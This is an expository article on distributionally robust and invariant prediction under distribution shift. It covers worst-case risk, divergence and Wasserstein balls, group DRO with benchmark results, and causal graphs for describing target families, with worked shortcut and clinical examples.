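# Distributionally robust and invariant prediction across a family of target distributions

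## Predicting when the target distribution is not the training distribution

Distributionally robust and invariant prediction is a branch of statistics and machine learning that studies predictors trained on data from one distribution and used on data from others. A predictor is any rule that takes the measured features of a case (a patient's cholesterol, the pixels of a photograph) and returns a guess at its label (ill or healthy, cow or camel). Textbook theory assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, but in practice they often don't. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, describe a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner. Its vendor and calibration differ from those of older machines, so its images look different, and software trained on the older images performs poorly on them.

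A hospital that already owns the new scanner can collect images from it and adjust the software. But work on robust and invariant prediction mostly assumes that the developer doesn't know what the next distribution will be and can at best describe a range of candidates. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat this as the usual case, since a developer seldom knows the target before deployment and can't gather data from it.

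### Risk and ordinary training

Write X for the features, Y for the label and P for a joint distribution of the two. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each guess. The zero-one loss, for example, is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The risk of a predictor f under P is its expected loss:

R(f; P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where (X, Y) follows P.

Under zero-one loss, the risk is the error rate. The features may not determine the label; for example, two patients with the same cholesterol level can have different outcomes. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) therefore gives Y a conditional distribution at each value of X, which allows for noisy labels and unmeasured influences.

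The source distribution, S, is the one that supplies the training data. A target distribution, T, is one on which somebody will use the predictor. Nobody sees S itself, only n examples from it, so ordinary training replaces the risk with the average loss on those examples. From a class H of candidate predictors it picks

f̂ = the f in H that minimizes (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It comes with guarantees. For a finite class H and zero-one loss, Kouw and Loog give a standard one: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the average training error by no more than

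√[(log |H| + log(2/δ)) / 2n].

The gap between the average loss on a sample from S and the risk under S shrinks as the sample size n grows. But the bound on this gap does not constrain R(f; T), the risk under the target distribution, no matter how many examples we draw from S.

### What can change between source and target

A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) and P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X | Y), and the common names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

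Under covariate shift, the distribution of the features changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Kouw and Loog give the example of a survey on whether a city is overpopulated. An interviewer on the main square mostly meets people who live in the crowded center, and so hears "yes" too often. The relationship between where people live and what they answer is the same in the sample as in the whole city, and only the mix of people differs.

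Under label shift (Kouw and Loog call it prior shift), the label frequencies change while P(X | Y) stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of an infectious disease. Prevention makes infections rarer, but people who fall ill still show the same symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X). A clinic may train a model to predict complications of flu and later broaden its definition of a complication, so that the same patient gets a different label. Kouw and Loog reserve the term for cases in which P(X) stays the same. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, apply it whenever P(Y | X) differs between two sources of data. The wider usage is more useful because P(X) and P(Y | X) often change together. Label shift alone changes P(Y | X), because the same cough is weaker evidence of a disease when the disease is rarer.

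When the developer knows the target, the kind of shift determines what data are needed to correct for it. The basic method weights each training example by how much more probable it is under T than under S. For covariate shift the weight is T(X)/S(X), which can be estimated with unlabeled cases from the target. For label shift it is T(Y)/S(Y), which requires only the target's label frequencies. For concept shift, Kouw and Loog point out that estimating the changed P(Y | X) requires labeled cases from the target, and a developer who doesn't yet know the target has none.

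### Target families and worst-case risk

Instead of a single T, then, the developer names a target family 𝒫, the set of target distributions for which the predictor is meant to work. The worst-case risk of f is the largest risk it has on any member:

W(f; 𝒫) = sup of R(f; P) over all P in 𝒫

("sup" is the maximum, or the least upper bound if no member attains it). A predictor that minimizes W has the lowest guaranteed limit on its risk, because its risk will not exceed W whichever member of the family is the target. Using this criterion requires no probabilities over the members, which is useful when nobody can say how likely each one is. It is conservative for the same reason, since an unusual member is not given less weight for being unlikely and can alone determine which predictor is chosen.

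### Causes, interventions and environments

Claims about which distributions might turn up are mostly claims about causes, and the field takes its language for them from causal inference. A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A structural causal model supplies the equations behind the graph, giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and noise. The direct causes of the label are its causal parents. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a model with three equations:

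X₁ ← N₁, Y ← X₁ + N₂, X₂ ← Y + N₃,

where the noise terms N₁ and N₂ have variance σ² and N₃ has variance 1. X₁ is the causal parent of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose somebody sets X₂ to a million. Y does not change, because X₂ is absent from its equation. But with σ² = 10, a least-squares predictor on both features puts a weight of 10/11 on X₂, so its predictions are wrong by about 900,000. Regression on X₁ alone has a weight of 1 both before and after the intervention.

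Reddy and colleagues work out how the distribution shift depends on where an unobserved variable U enters the graph relating the features X and the label Y. If U affects Y and Y affects X, a change in the distribution of U produces label shift, and P(X | Y) stays fixed. If U affects X and X affects Y, it produces covariate shift, and P(Y | X) stays fixed. If U affects both X and Y directly, it is a hidden confounder, and P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change at once. The distribution of X and Y given U stays fixed in that case, but this is of little use when U can't be observed.

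An environment is one of several distinct sources of data, such as a hospital or a year. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives two examples: records from ten countries, each labeled with its country, and economic data divided into consecutive blocks of time. He distinguishes the environments in the data from the much larger set on which the predictor has to work, which might include every other country or all future states of the economy. Arjovsky and colleagues object to the habit of shuffling all records together before training, because it destroys the information on how the distribution varies from source to source.

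### A reliable feature and a shortcut

A small example shows why the choice of family matters. It adapts a construction from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), which reduces an existing test problem to two bits. In the original problem, the color of a handwritten digit predicts its class in training but is misleading later.

The label Y is +1 or −1, each half the time. There are two features, also +1 or −1. The reliable feature agrees with Y in 80% of cases under every distribution considered. The other feature is a shortcut. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as an easily represented feature that predicts the label in training but whose association with it changes under the relevant shifts. Here the shortcut agrees with Y in a share p of cases, with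 p = 0.9 in training. The two features are independent given Y. Arjovsky and colleagues give the same kind of example with photographs of cows, where the animal's shape is the reliable feature and a green background is a shortcut that works only while cows are photographed on pasture.

| Which features agree with Y | Share of cases at p = 0.9 | Share of cases at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.72 | 0.08 |
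| Shortcut only | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reliable feature only | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.18 |

In training, the two features disagree in 26% of cases, and the shortcut is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. The best rule on the source distribution therefore follows the shortcut and ignores the reliable feature, with a risk of 0.10 compared with 0.20 for following the reliable feature. With a decent amount of data, ERM will find this rule. The guarantee above also applies. Only 16 rules map two binary features to a binary guess, so with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the true error on the source distribution exceeds the training error by at most about 0.018. But when p drops to 0.1, the rule's error rate rises to 0.90, far worse than random guessing.

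Kamath and colleagues report the same collapse in their version, which uses slightly different numbers and a squared loss. When the link between color and label flips, the ERM predictor has a loss of 0.985. Always guessing zero gives a loss of 0.5, and the best predictor based on the reliable bit gives 0.375.

Monitoring either feature separately would not have detected the shift, because each feature is still +1 half the time at every p. The label also stays balanced. But the joint distribution of the features changes, and so does the probability of the label given both features. When the reliable feature is +1 and the shortcut is −1, the probability that Y = +1 is 0.31 at p = 0.9 and 0.97 at p = 0.1. Given only that the reliable feature is +1, the probability is 0.80 at every p, so a developer who drops the shortcut faces no concept shift.

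Whether to drop it is another matter. Under zero-one loss the shortcut rule has risk 1 − p and the reliable rule has risk 0.20 everywhere, which gives the following picture:

| Rule | Risk in training (p = 0.9) | Risk at p = 0.1 | Worst-case risk, p from 0.85 to 0.95 | Worst-case risk, p from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shortcut | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Follow the reliable feature | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

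If p can take any value, the reliable rule has a much smaller worst-case risk. If p stays between 0.85 and 0.95, the shortcut rule is better on every member of the family. The shortcut rule has the smaller worst-case risk exactly when the lowest p in the family is above 0.8. The right predictor therefore depends on the family, and even a large training set with p = 0.9 is equally compatible with both families.

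A developer who knew the target distribution would do better still. If they knew p was 0.1, their best rule would be to guess the opposite of the shortcut, which has a risk of 0.10. The reliable rule, which doesn't require knowing p, has a risk of 0.20.

### Five views and three questions

Researchers have proposed quite different ways to choose the predictor. Five views cover most of them.

1. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the largest risk over a set built from the training data, which may be all distributions within a chosen distance of the training distribution, as in Duchi and Namkoong, or all mixtures of labeled subgroups (group DRO).
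2. Makar and colleagues start from a causal graph, state which link in it can change, and derive a predictor that has the same risk on every distribution such a change can produce.
3. Arjovsky and colleagues compare several training environments to learn which relations between features and label hold in all of them, and build the predictor on those relations.
4. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, guard against shifts up to a chosen size, and accept less than full invariance in return for lower risk on data like the training data.
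5. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, recommend training the best possible model on all available features, having found on 16 prediction tasks that such models had better accuracy than models on causal features, both inside and outside the training domain.

These views differ on three questions. One is when an invariant predictor has the smallest worst-case risk. In the two-feature example, it does when p ranges from 0 to 1 but not when p ranges from 0.85 to 0.95. Bühlmann connects invariance with worst-case risk for linear models. The causal coefficients minimize the worst-case squared error if the perturbations can be arbitrarily strong and act on the features without changing the equation for the label. Researchers dispute how far this result extends beyond these conditions.

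Limited data also restricts what anyone can guarantee. If p = 0.9 throughout the training set, nothing in the data shows that p can change, whereas two environments with p = 0.9 and p = 0.8 would reveal the shortcut. Learning from environments assumes that the shortcut's link to the label varies across the training environments while the useful link stays fixed, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes explicit. Even then, Kamath and colleagues warn that it is impossible in general to find a predictor that is invariant over a broad family from a narrow range of training environments, though they give conditions under which it can be done.

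Protecting against every p doubles the error on the training distribution, from 0.10 to 0.20, which is unnecessary if p stays close to 0.9. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large and that exact invariance is too conservative. The analyst must still choose how large a shift to guard against. Duchi and Namkoong face the same choice when they set the radius around the training distribution, and they call a general theory of how to set it an important open question.

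## Guarding against the worst case in a set built from the training data

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) asks the developer how far the target distribution might lie from the source distribution S. The developer draws a set 𝒬 of distributions around S, treats it as the target family, and looks for the predictor that solves

minimize over f: sup of R(f; Q) over all Q in 𝒬.

Ordinary training is the special case in which 𝒬 contains only S. Basic DRO needs neither a causal graph nor data from a second source.

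Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, argue for guarding against the worst case because models can do well on average and still fail on rare cases. One of their examples is a model that judges whether two sentences contradict each other. The crowdworkers who wrote its training sentences often used words like "never" in contradictions, so the model can score well by spotting negation, but it then fails on contradictions without negation.

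Researchers describe the inner maximization as a game in which the developer fixes f and an adversary then picks the distribution in 𝒬 on which f does worst. Versions of DRO differ in which distributions the adversary can choose from.

### Reweighting cases and moving them

The most studied sets are divergence balls. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, define them through the density ratio w(x, y) = Q(x, y)/S(x, y), which is above 1 for cases that Q makes more common. A convex function φ with φ(1) = 0 turns the ratio into a distance:

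D(Q‖S) = E_S[φ(w)].

Choosing φ(w) = w log w gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and φ(w) = (w − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence. The ball of radius ρ contains every Q with D(Q‖S) ≤ ρ. Since the risk under Q equals E_S[w · ℓ], picking a distribution from the ball amounts to picking a weight for each case. The weights can't be negative, they must average 1, and the average of φ(w) can't exceed ρ. The adversary raises the weight of high-loss cases within those limits.

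Some researchers shrink the radius in proportion to 1/n, which protects against random variation in a finite sample from S, but Hu and colleagues keep it fixed however much data there is, because they want protection against a real change of distribution.

Choosing a separate weight for every case looks like a hard problem, but a standard duality result reduces it to a search over two numbers, λ > 0 and t:

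worst-case risk = inf over λ and t of { t + λρ + λ E_S[φ*((ℓ − t)/λ)] }.

Here φ*(y) is the largest value of yw − φ(w) over all w ≥ 0. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) calls it the convex conjugate of φ and uses the dual to study how the worst-case value behaves as the radius shrinks. The dual turns the game into a single minimization over f, λ and t.

A second kind of set caps the weights. Suppose no case may receive a weight above 1/α. The adversary then does best by giving the full 1/α to the worst share α of the cases and nothing to the rest, and the worst-case risk is the average loss on that worst share. This quantity is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It fits the formula above with φ equal to 0 up to 1/α and infinite beyond. The conjugate is then max(0, y)/α, λ drops out, and what remains is

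CVaR_α = min over t of { t + (1/α) E_S[max(0, ℓ − t)] }.

The best t is the loss that separates the worst share from the rest, and cases with a loss below t contribute nothing.

Neither set lets the adversary add examples that are missing from the training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) points out that a divergence ball around a finite sample contains only reweighted versions of that sample. If the training photographs include no cow on sand, no choice of weights will produce one. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) makes the same point about the Kullback–Leibler ball, and concludes from numerical tests that the worst cases in a Wasserstein ball are more realistic.

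In a Wasserstein ball, the adversary can change one case into another at a cost the developer sets, for example the distance between their features. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 between Q and S is the smallest average cost of turning S into Q, and the radius of the ball limits that average cost. Guarding against this adversary need not make the computation much harder. According to *Robust risk aggregation with neural networks* (2018), Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that, under mild assumptions, the robust problem belongs to the same complexity class as the ordinary one when the ball is centered on a discrete distribution.

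### Why a generic set prefers the shortcut

DRO does not guarantee that the trained predictor will drop a shortcut. In the two-feature example, the shortcut rule errs on 10% of training cases and the reliable rule on 20%. If the adversary concentrates on the worst 20% of cases for each rule, the shortcut rule errs on 50% of them and the reliable rule on 100%. The shortcut rule's figure is lower because its errors fill only half of that 20%. DRO therefore chooses the shortcut rule, as ERM does.

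Changing α won't reverse the ranking of the two rules. Under zero-one loss every error has the same loss, so a rule with error rate R has a CVaR of R/α, capped at 1. The rule with fewer training errors therefore has a lower CVaR than the other, or an equal one if both reach the cap.

Making the set big enough to include the feared target doesn't help either. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, cases in which the shortcut is wrong become nine times as common, so the cap on the weights must be at least 9. With a cap of 9, the shortcut rule has a worst-case risk of 0.90. But the same cap admits a distribution on which the reliable feature is always wrong, so the reliable rule has a worst-case risk of 1.00. The developer knows that this distribution won't occur but can't build that knowledge into a ball.

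Hu and colleagues proved a general version for divergence balls. Under zero-one loss, as long as the worst-case risk stays below 1, one classifier has a smaller worst-case risk than another exactly when it has a smaller ordinary risk, so the same classifiers minimize both. A developer who uses this worst-case risk to choose a training setting will therefore pick the one with the fewest errors on the source distribution.

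Zero-one loss is too hard to optimize, so in practice developers train with a smooth or convex substitute such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems about this case. With unlimited data and no restriction on the class of predictors, robust training with the common substitutes has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for the source distribution. With finite data and a restricted class, any solution where the gradient is zero also has zero gradient under ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large mistakes more severely. This makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without dependably protecting it against the shift.

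The objection is weaker for regression, where the developer trains and evaluates with the same squared loss. In that case a steeper loss may lower the worst-case squared error, although it can also let a few bad records in the training data dominate the fit.

The theorem doesn't apply to a Wasserstein ball, but the underlying problem remains. Suppose that flipping either feature costs 1 and that the adversary can't change labels. With an average budget of ε per case, the adversary adds ε to the error rate of both rules, so the shortcut rule's is still lower. Now suppose that flipping the reliable feature costs 4. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.1 takes a budget of 0.8, which raises the shortcut rule's error rate to 0.90 but the reliable rule's only to 0.40. The reliable rule now has the lower worst-case error rate because the developer used knowledge of which feature is reliable to set the costs.

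### Sets built from groups

Hu and colleagues drew the conclusion that the developer has to restrict the adversary with outside knowledge. They divide the training data into categories and assume that only the frequencies of the categories change, while the distribution within each stays fixed. The adversary gets one weight per category instead of one per case. Group DRO, as Sagawa and colleagues define it, removes the limit on the size of the change as well. With groups P₁, …, P_m, its set contains every mixture

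Q = q₁P₁ + … + q_mP_m, with all q_g ≥ 0 and Σ q_g = 1.

The risk of a mixture is the weighted average of the group risks, so the worst-case risk is the largest group risk, reached when all the weight is on that group.

For data with a known shortcut, Sagawa and colleagues form one group for each combination of label and shortcut, which gives four groups in the two-feature example. The shortcut agrees with the label in two groups, each with 45% of the training cases, and disagrees in the other two, each with 5%. The shortcut rule errs on every case in the two small groups. The reliable rule errs on 20% of each group, and no rule based on the two features has a lower error in its worst group, so group DRO selects the reliable rule.

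The Pearson divergence shows what has changed. For a moderate radius, Hu and colleagues write the worst-case risk over categories as

ordinary risk + √ρ × standard deviation of the risk across categories.

Treating each case as its own category gives the formula for an ordinary Pearson ball. Across single cases, the zero-one loss has a standard deviation of 0.3 for the shortcut rule and 0.4 for the reliable rule, so the shortcut rule does better at every radius. Across the four groups, the standard deviation is still 0.3 for the shortcut rule but 0 for the reliable rule.

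| What the adversary may choose | Worst-case risk, shortcut rule | Worst-case risk, reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any 20% of the cases | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Weights on single cases, Pearson radius 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Weights on the four groups, Pearson radius 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Any mixture of the four groups | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Critics often complain that DRO guards against distributions that will never occur in practice. Sagawa and colleagues agree when the set is a large divergence ball, but reply that group sets extend further from the training data in far fewer directions. This reply is only partly convincing, because the full set of mixtures includes a target that consists entirely of one 5% group, and protecting against it doubles the error rate on the source distribution in the example. A developer who finds this excessive can keep the groups and limit the radius. In the formula above,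 the reliable rule does better once ρ exceeds 1/9, the radius at which the adversary can push p down to 0.8.

Hu and colleagues tested a limited radius on eight classification datasets, with linear models and the class labels as categories. On the *adult* dataset, the category-based method lowered the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On *satimage*, it brought no gain. Hu and colleagues expected a gain from this method, since it minimizes a close relative of the quantity they measured, so the results for the plain divergence ball are more informative. The plain ball had a higher worst-case error over categories than ERM on five of the eight datasets, a lower one on two and the same on one.

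### The group DRO algorithm

Recomputing the loss of every group before each update would be slow on a large dataset. Sagawa and colleagues instead update the predictor and the group weights in alternation. Jo and colleagues write out the steps for one training case at a time:

1. Start with an initial predictor and weights q₁, …, q_m, for instance all equal to 1/m.
2. Draw a group g at random, each with the same probability, and draw a training case from it.
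3. Compute the predictor's loss ℓ on that case.
4. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
5. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
6. Change the predictor's parameters by a gradient step on ℓ of size η_θ q_g, and return to step 2.

A group's weight grows exponentially with the predictor's accumulated loss on it, and a larger weight means larger corrections when that group is drawn. Suppose the current predictor follows the shortcut, η_q = 0.1, and step 4 uses zero-one loss. After ten draws from each of the four groups, each small group's weight has risen from 0.25 to about 0.37, and each large group's weight has fallen to about 0.13.

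An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at every iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their algorithm instead adjusts the group weights gradually, which also allowed them to prove convergence. When the loss is convex in the parameters, the average of the predictors over T steps has a worst-group loss within order 1/√T of the lowest possible. Neural networks don't satisfy the convexity condition, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is empirical. A pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

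### Networks that memorize the small groups

Sagawa and colleagues (2019) tested the method on three datasets, each with a known shortcut. In Waterbirds, which they assembled from existing photographs, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the shortcut is gender. The smallest group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the shortcut is negation words. They fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network, on the first two datasets and BERT, a language model, on the third.

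In the first experiments, group DRO largely failed to improve on ERM. With default settings, both methods fitted almost every training case, including those in the smallest groups. A network with almost no loss on any group is already close to optimal for both objectives, so reweighting the groups changes little. On new data from CelebA, ERM had an average accuracy of 94.8% but only 41.1% on the worst group, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy was also 41.1%.

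The remedy was to stop the networks from memorizing. Sagawa and colleagues tried a much stronger penalty on large parameters (1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA, instead of the default 0.0001) and, separately, a much shorter training run. The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst group of the test data.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, default settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
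| Group DRO, default settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

When a network can't fit all the training data, ERM fits the small groups poorly because they hardly affect the average loss, while group DRO fits them better. With early stopping, group DRO's average accuracy was only about 1 to 3 points below ERM's. The strong penalty didn't help BERT, so the right kind of regularization depends on the model.

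Even the restrained networks did worse on new cases than on training cases, especially in small groups. On Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This pushes the training loss lower in small groups, where a larger gap is expected. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

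In the two-feature example, the weights don't need to adapt, because equal weights on the four groups give the unconfounded distribution, in which label and shortcut are independent, and this already makes the reliable rule the best one. Adapting the weights did help when Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with training that draws equally from every group, tuning both over the same range of penalties. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, against 88.0% and 83.3% for equal weighting. On MultiNLI, group DRO reached 77.7%, while equal weighting reached 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ERM.

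For convex losses and convex sets, the DRO solution is always optimal under some fixed weighting, but finding that weighting requires solving the DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such a weighting may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to 1.0.

Later comparisons have been less consistent than these results suggest. For group DRO on Waterbirds, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 78.6%, taken from a 2023 benchmark, while Jo and colleagues list 90.6%. Park and colleagues' new method adds a penalty on shortcut directions in the network's internal representation to a worst-group loss, and it reaches 91.2%. Its improvement on group DRO is therefore 12.6 or 0.6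 percentage points, depending on which earlier figure is used. On CelebA, where the published figures for group DRO agree better, the new method reaches 91.4%, compared with 89.0% for group DRO.

### Shifts within a group

Group DRO's guarantee depends on each group having the same distribution in use as in training. If the reliable feature's agreement with the label dropped from 80% to 60% within one of the four groups, the reliable rule's worst-group risk would rise from 0.20 to 0.40, and the set of mixtures does not include such a shift. The assumption is most doubtful for the smallest groups, whose few training cases may not be typical.

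Jo and colleagues respond with a set that has two levels. The adversary chooses any group proportions, as before, and can also replace each group distribution P_g by a nearby Q_g:

𝒬 = { Σ q_g Q_g : W∞(Q_g, P_g) ≤ ε_g for every group }.

W∞ is a Wasserstein distance that limits how far any single case may move, whereas the order-1 distance limits the average movement. Jo and colleagues measure movement in the network's last hidden layer, so that a small distance should mean a small change in content rather than in pixels, and they don't allow labels to change. They set ε_g = ε/√n_g, so cases in smaller groups may move farther. They train with the group DRO algorithm, but before computing the loss they shift the case's internal representation by up to ε_g in the direction that raises the loss. This minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case risk rather than the risk itself, because some shifted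 representations correspond to no real image.

Tests of the two-level method changed the smallest group between training and testing. In one version of CelebA, the blond men wear no glasses in the training images but all wear them in the test images. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8% on this version, while the two-level method's fell from 90.4% to 72.1%. In a version of Waterbirds where the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing, the two-level method scored 93.7% and group DRO 91.7%.

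The evidence that the problem exists is stronger than the evidence that this method solves it. Group DRO lost about 30 points when the shift involved an ordinary attribute such as glasses, and every other method in the comparison that uses group labels also did badly on that version, scoring between 50% and 61%. But Jo and colleagues designed the shifts themselves and tuned ε with their own procedure. Without a shift, their method led group DRO by about one point on CelebA and 0.2 on Waterbirds.

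### Missing group labels and very small groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training case, but not for the cases the predictor is later used on. Hospitals rarely record which images carry a given scanner's color cast, and a developer who hasn't noticed a shortcut can't label it. Sagawa and colleagues say the groups needn't be perfect, because group DRO still did well in their supplementary tests when the groups were imperfectly specified.

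Other methods infer the groups. JTT ("just train twice") trains an ordinary network, uses the cases it gets wrong as a stand-in for the small groups, and trains again with extra weight on those cases. Jo and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.5%, compared with 47.7% for ERM and 89.3% for group DRO. SSA, which infers the groups using a limited validation set, reaches 89.8%. On these benchmarks, a developer can do without most of the group labels.

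However, even the smallest groups in these benchmarks have dozens or hundreds of training cases. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested a harder setting that they consider typical of medicine. They built eight versions of four image datasets. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only 8 training and 2 validation images in each minority group. A ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions. They applied each correction method to a network that had already learned the shortcut, whereas group DRO is usually used from the start.

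With correct group labels, group DRO raised the average accuracy across groups on all nine datasets, by 0.3 to 17.3 points, and raised worst-group accuracy on eight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 9.2% to 53.9% on tissue images where the shortcut was the hospital's color cast. It fell from 7.3% to 4.8% on smiling faces where the shortcut was a watermark.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation did best, with the highest average across groups on six of the nine. It alters each image until the network's prediction changes, has a teacher check whether the true class has changed too, and adds the altered image to the training set if the true class is still the same. This result is limited evidence against group DRO, because Bender helped to develop the winning method and the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have.

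Delzer and Bender also repeated the tests with inferred group labels. They used a tool that clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each of the network's decisions, then sorted the clusters mostly by hand. This method produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. In one of the five, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. On a second version of the tissue images, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with correct labels but 38.6% with inferred ones, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%.

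The inferred labels gave a better result than the correct ones on the smiling faces, 40.8% against 4.8%. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the validation data. With two validation images in a minority group, the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so the choice among training settings depends largely on chance.

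## Describing the target family with causal knowledge

Group DRO worked in the two-feature example because the developer knew that only the frequencies of the four groups would change. A causal graph lets a developer state this kind of knowledge for any number of variables. If the arrows form no cycles, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

P(all variables) = product, over the variables, of P(variable | its direct causes).

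Each factor describes one mechanism, such as how a disease produces symptoms or how doctors prescribe a drug. The developer marks the factors that may differ when the model is used. The target family contains every distribution that results from replacing the marked factors and keeping the rest.

In the two-feature example, the factors are P(Y), P(reliable feature | Y) and P(shortcut | Y). If only P(shortcut | Y) is marked, the family covers every value of p from 0 to 1, and it also includes distributions where the shortcut agrees with one label more often than with the other. Unlike the reweighting set with a cap of 9, this family excludes the distribution on which the reliable feature is always wrong, because P(reliable feature | Y) is unmarked and would have to change.

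### An image graph and a clinical graph

Makar and colleagues use a graph for images in which the label Y (say, the animal) and the shortcut V (the background) both affect the image X. The label affects the image only through some part of its content, X*, such as the animal's shape. Their target family is

P(X | X*, V) · P(X* | Y) · P(Y) · P_t(V | Y),

where the first three factors come from the source distribution and P_t(V | Y) can be any conditional distribution.

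An expert who uses this formula must accept several claims. Neither the animal nor the background causes the other, so their association must come from something else, such as where the photographs were taken. Each animal appears with the same frequency in every target. X* can always be recovered from the image, so the background never hides the animal.

The family is smaller than group DRO's. Since P(X | Y, V) stays fixed, each member is a mixture of the groups formed by label and shortcut, but each label keeps the same share as in the source distribution. The family therefore excludes a target that consists entirely of one small group.

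A medical example comes from Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*. The task is to diagnose lung cancer T from chest pain C and aspirin use A. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking K, which the records omit, raises the risk of cancer and also of heart disease, for which doctors prescribe aspirin. The factors are

P(K) · P(T | K) · P(A | K) · P(C | T, A).

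Hospitals differ in their prescribing policy P(A | K), but the effects of cancer and aspirin on pain are the same everywhere.

Some invented numbers show what goes wrong. Suppose that 25% of patients smoke, and that 25% of smokers and 5% of other patients have cancer, which makes 10% overall. Among patients on aspirin, 60% of those with cancer and 10% of those without it have chest pain. The probability of cancer for a patient who has chest pain despite taking aspirin then depends on the hospital:

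| Who gets aspirin | Probability of cancer, given pain and aspirin |
|---|---|
| 80% of smokers, 20% of others | 0.54 |
| The same share of both | 0.40 |
| 20% of smokers, 80% of others | 0.30 |

In the first hospital, taking aspirin is a sign of smoking, and an ordinary predictor trained there will rely on that association. Dropping aspirin from the features would not solve the problem, because how common chest pain is also depends on how many patients take aspirin.

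Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria instead predict as if somebody had assigned aspirin without regard to smoking. Their estimator deletes the prescribing factor and uses

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) · P(C | T, A),

where do(A) stands for an intervention that sets A. For the patient above this gives 0.40 in every hospital. The estimator still uses aspirin to interpret the pain, but no longer as a clue to smoking.

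### Selection nodes and unstable arrows

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria add selection nodes to the graph to record which factors may change. Each selection node has one arrow, which points at a variable whose mechanism may vary arbitrarily between environments. In the aspirin graph, the selection node points at A. Other graphs use a single environment node, which may be linked to several variables.

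The selection node also provides a test for stability. A prediction is stable if the label is independent of every selection node given the features the prediction uses. The ordinary prediction from aspirin and pain fails because the relationship between aspirin use and smoking differs between hospitals. Only the empty set of features passes, and it gives every patient the 10% base rate.

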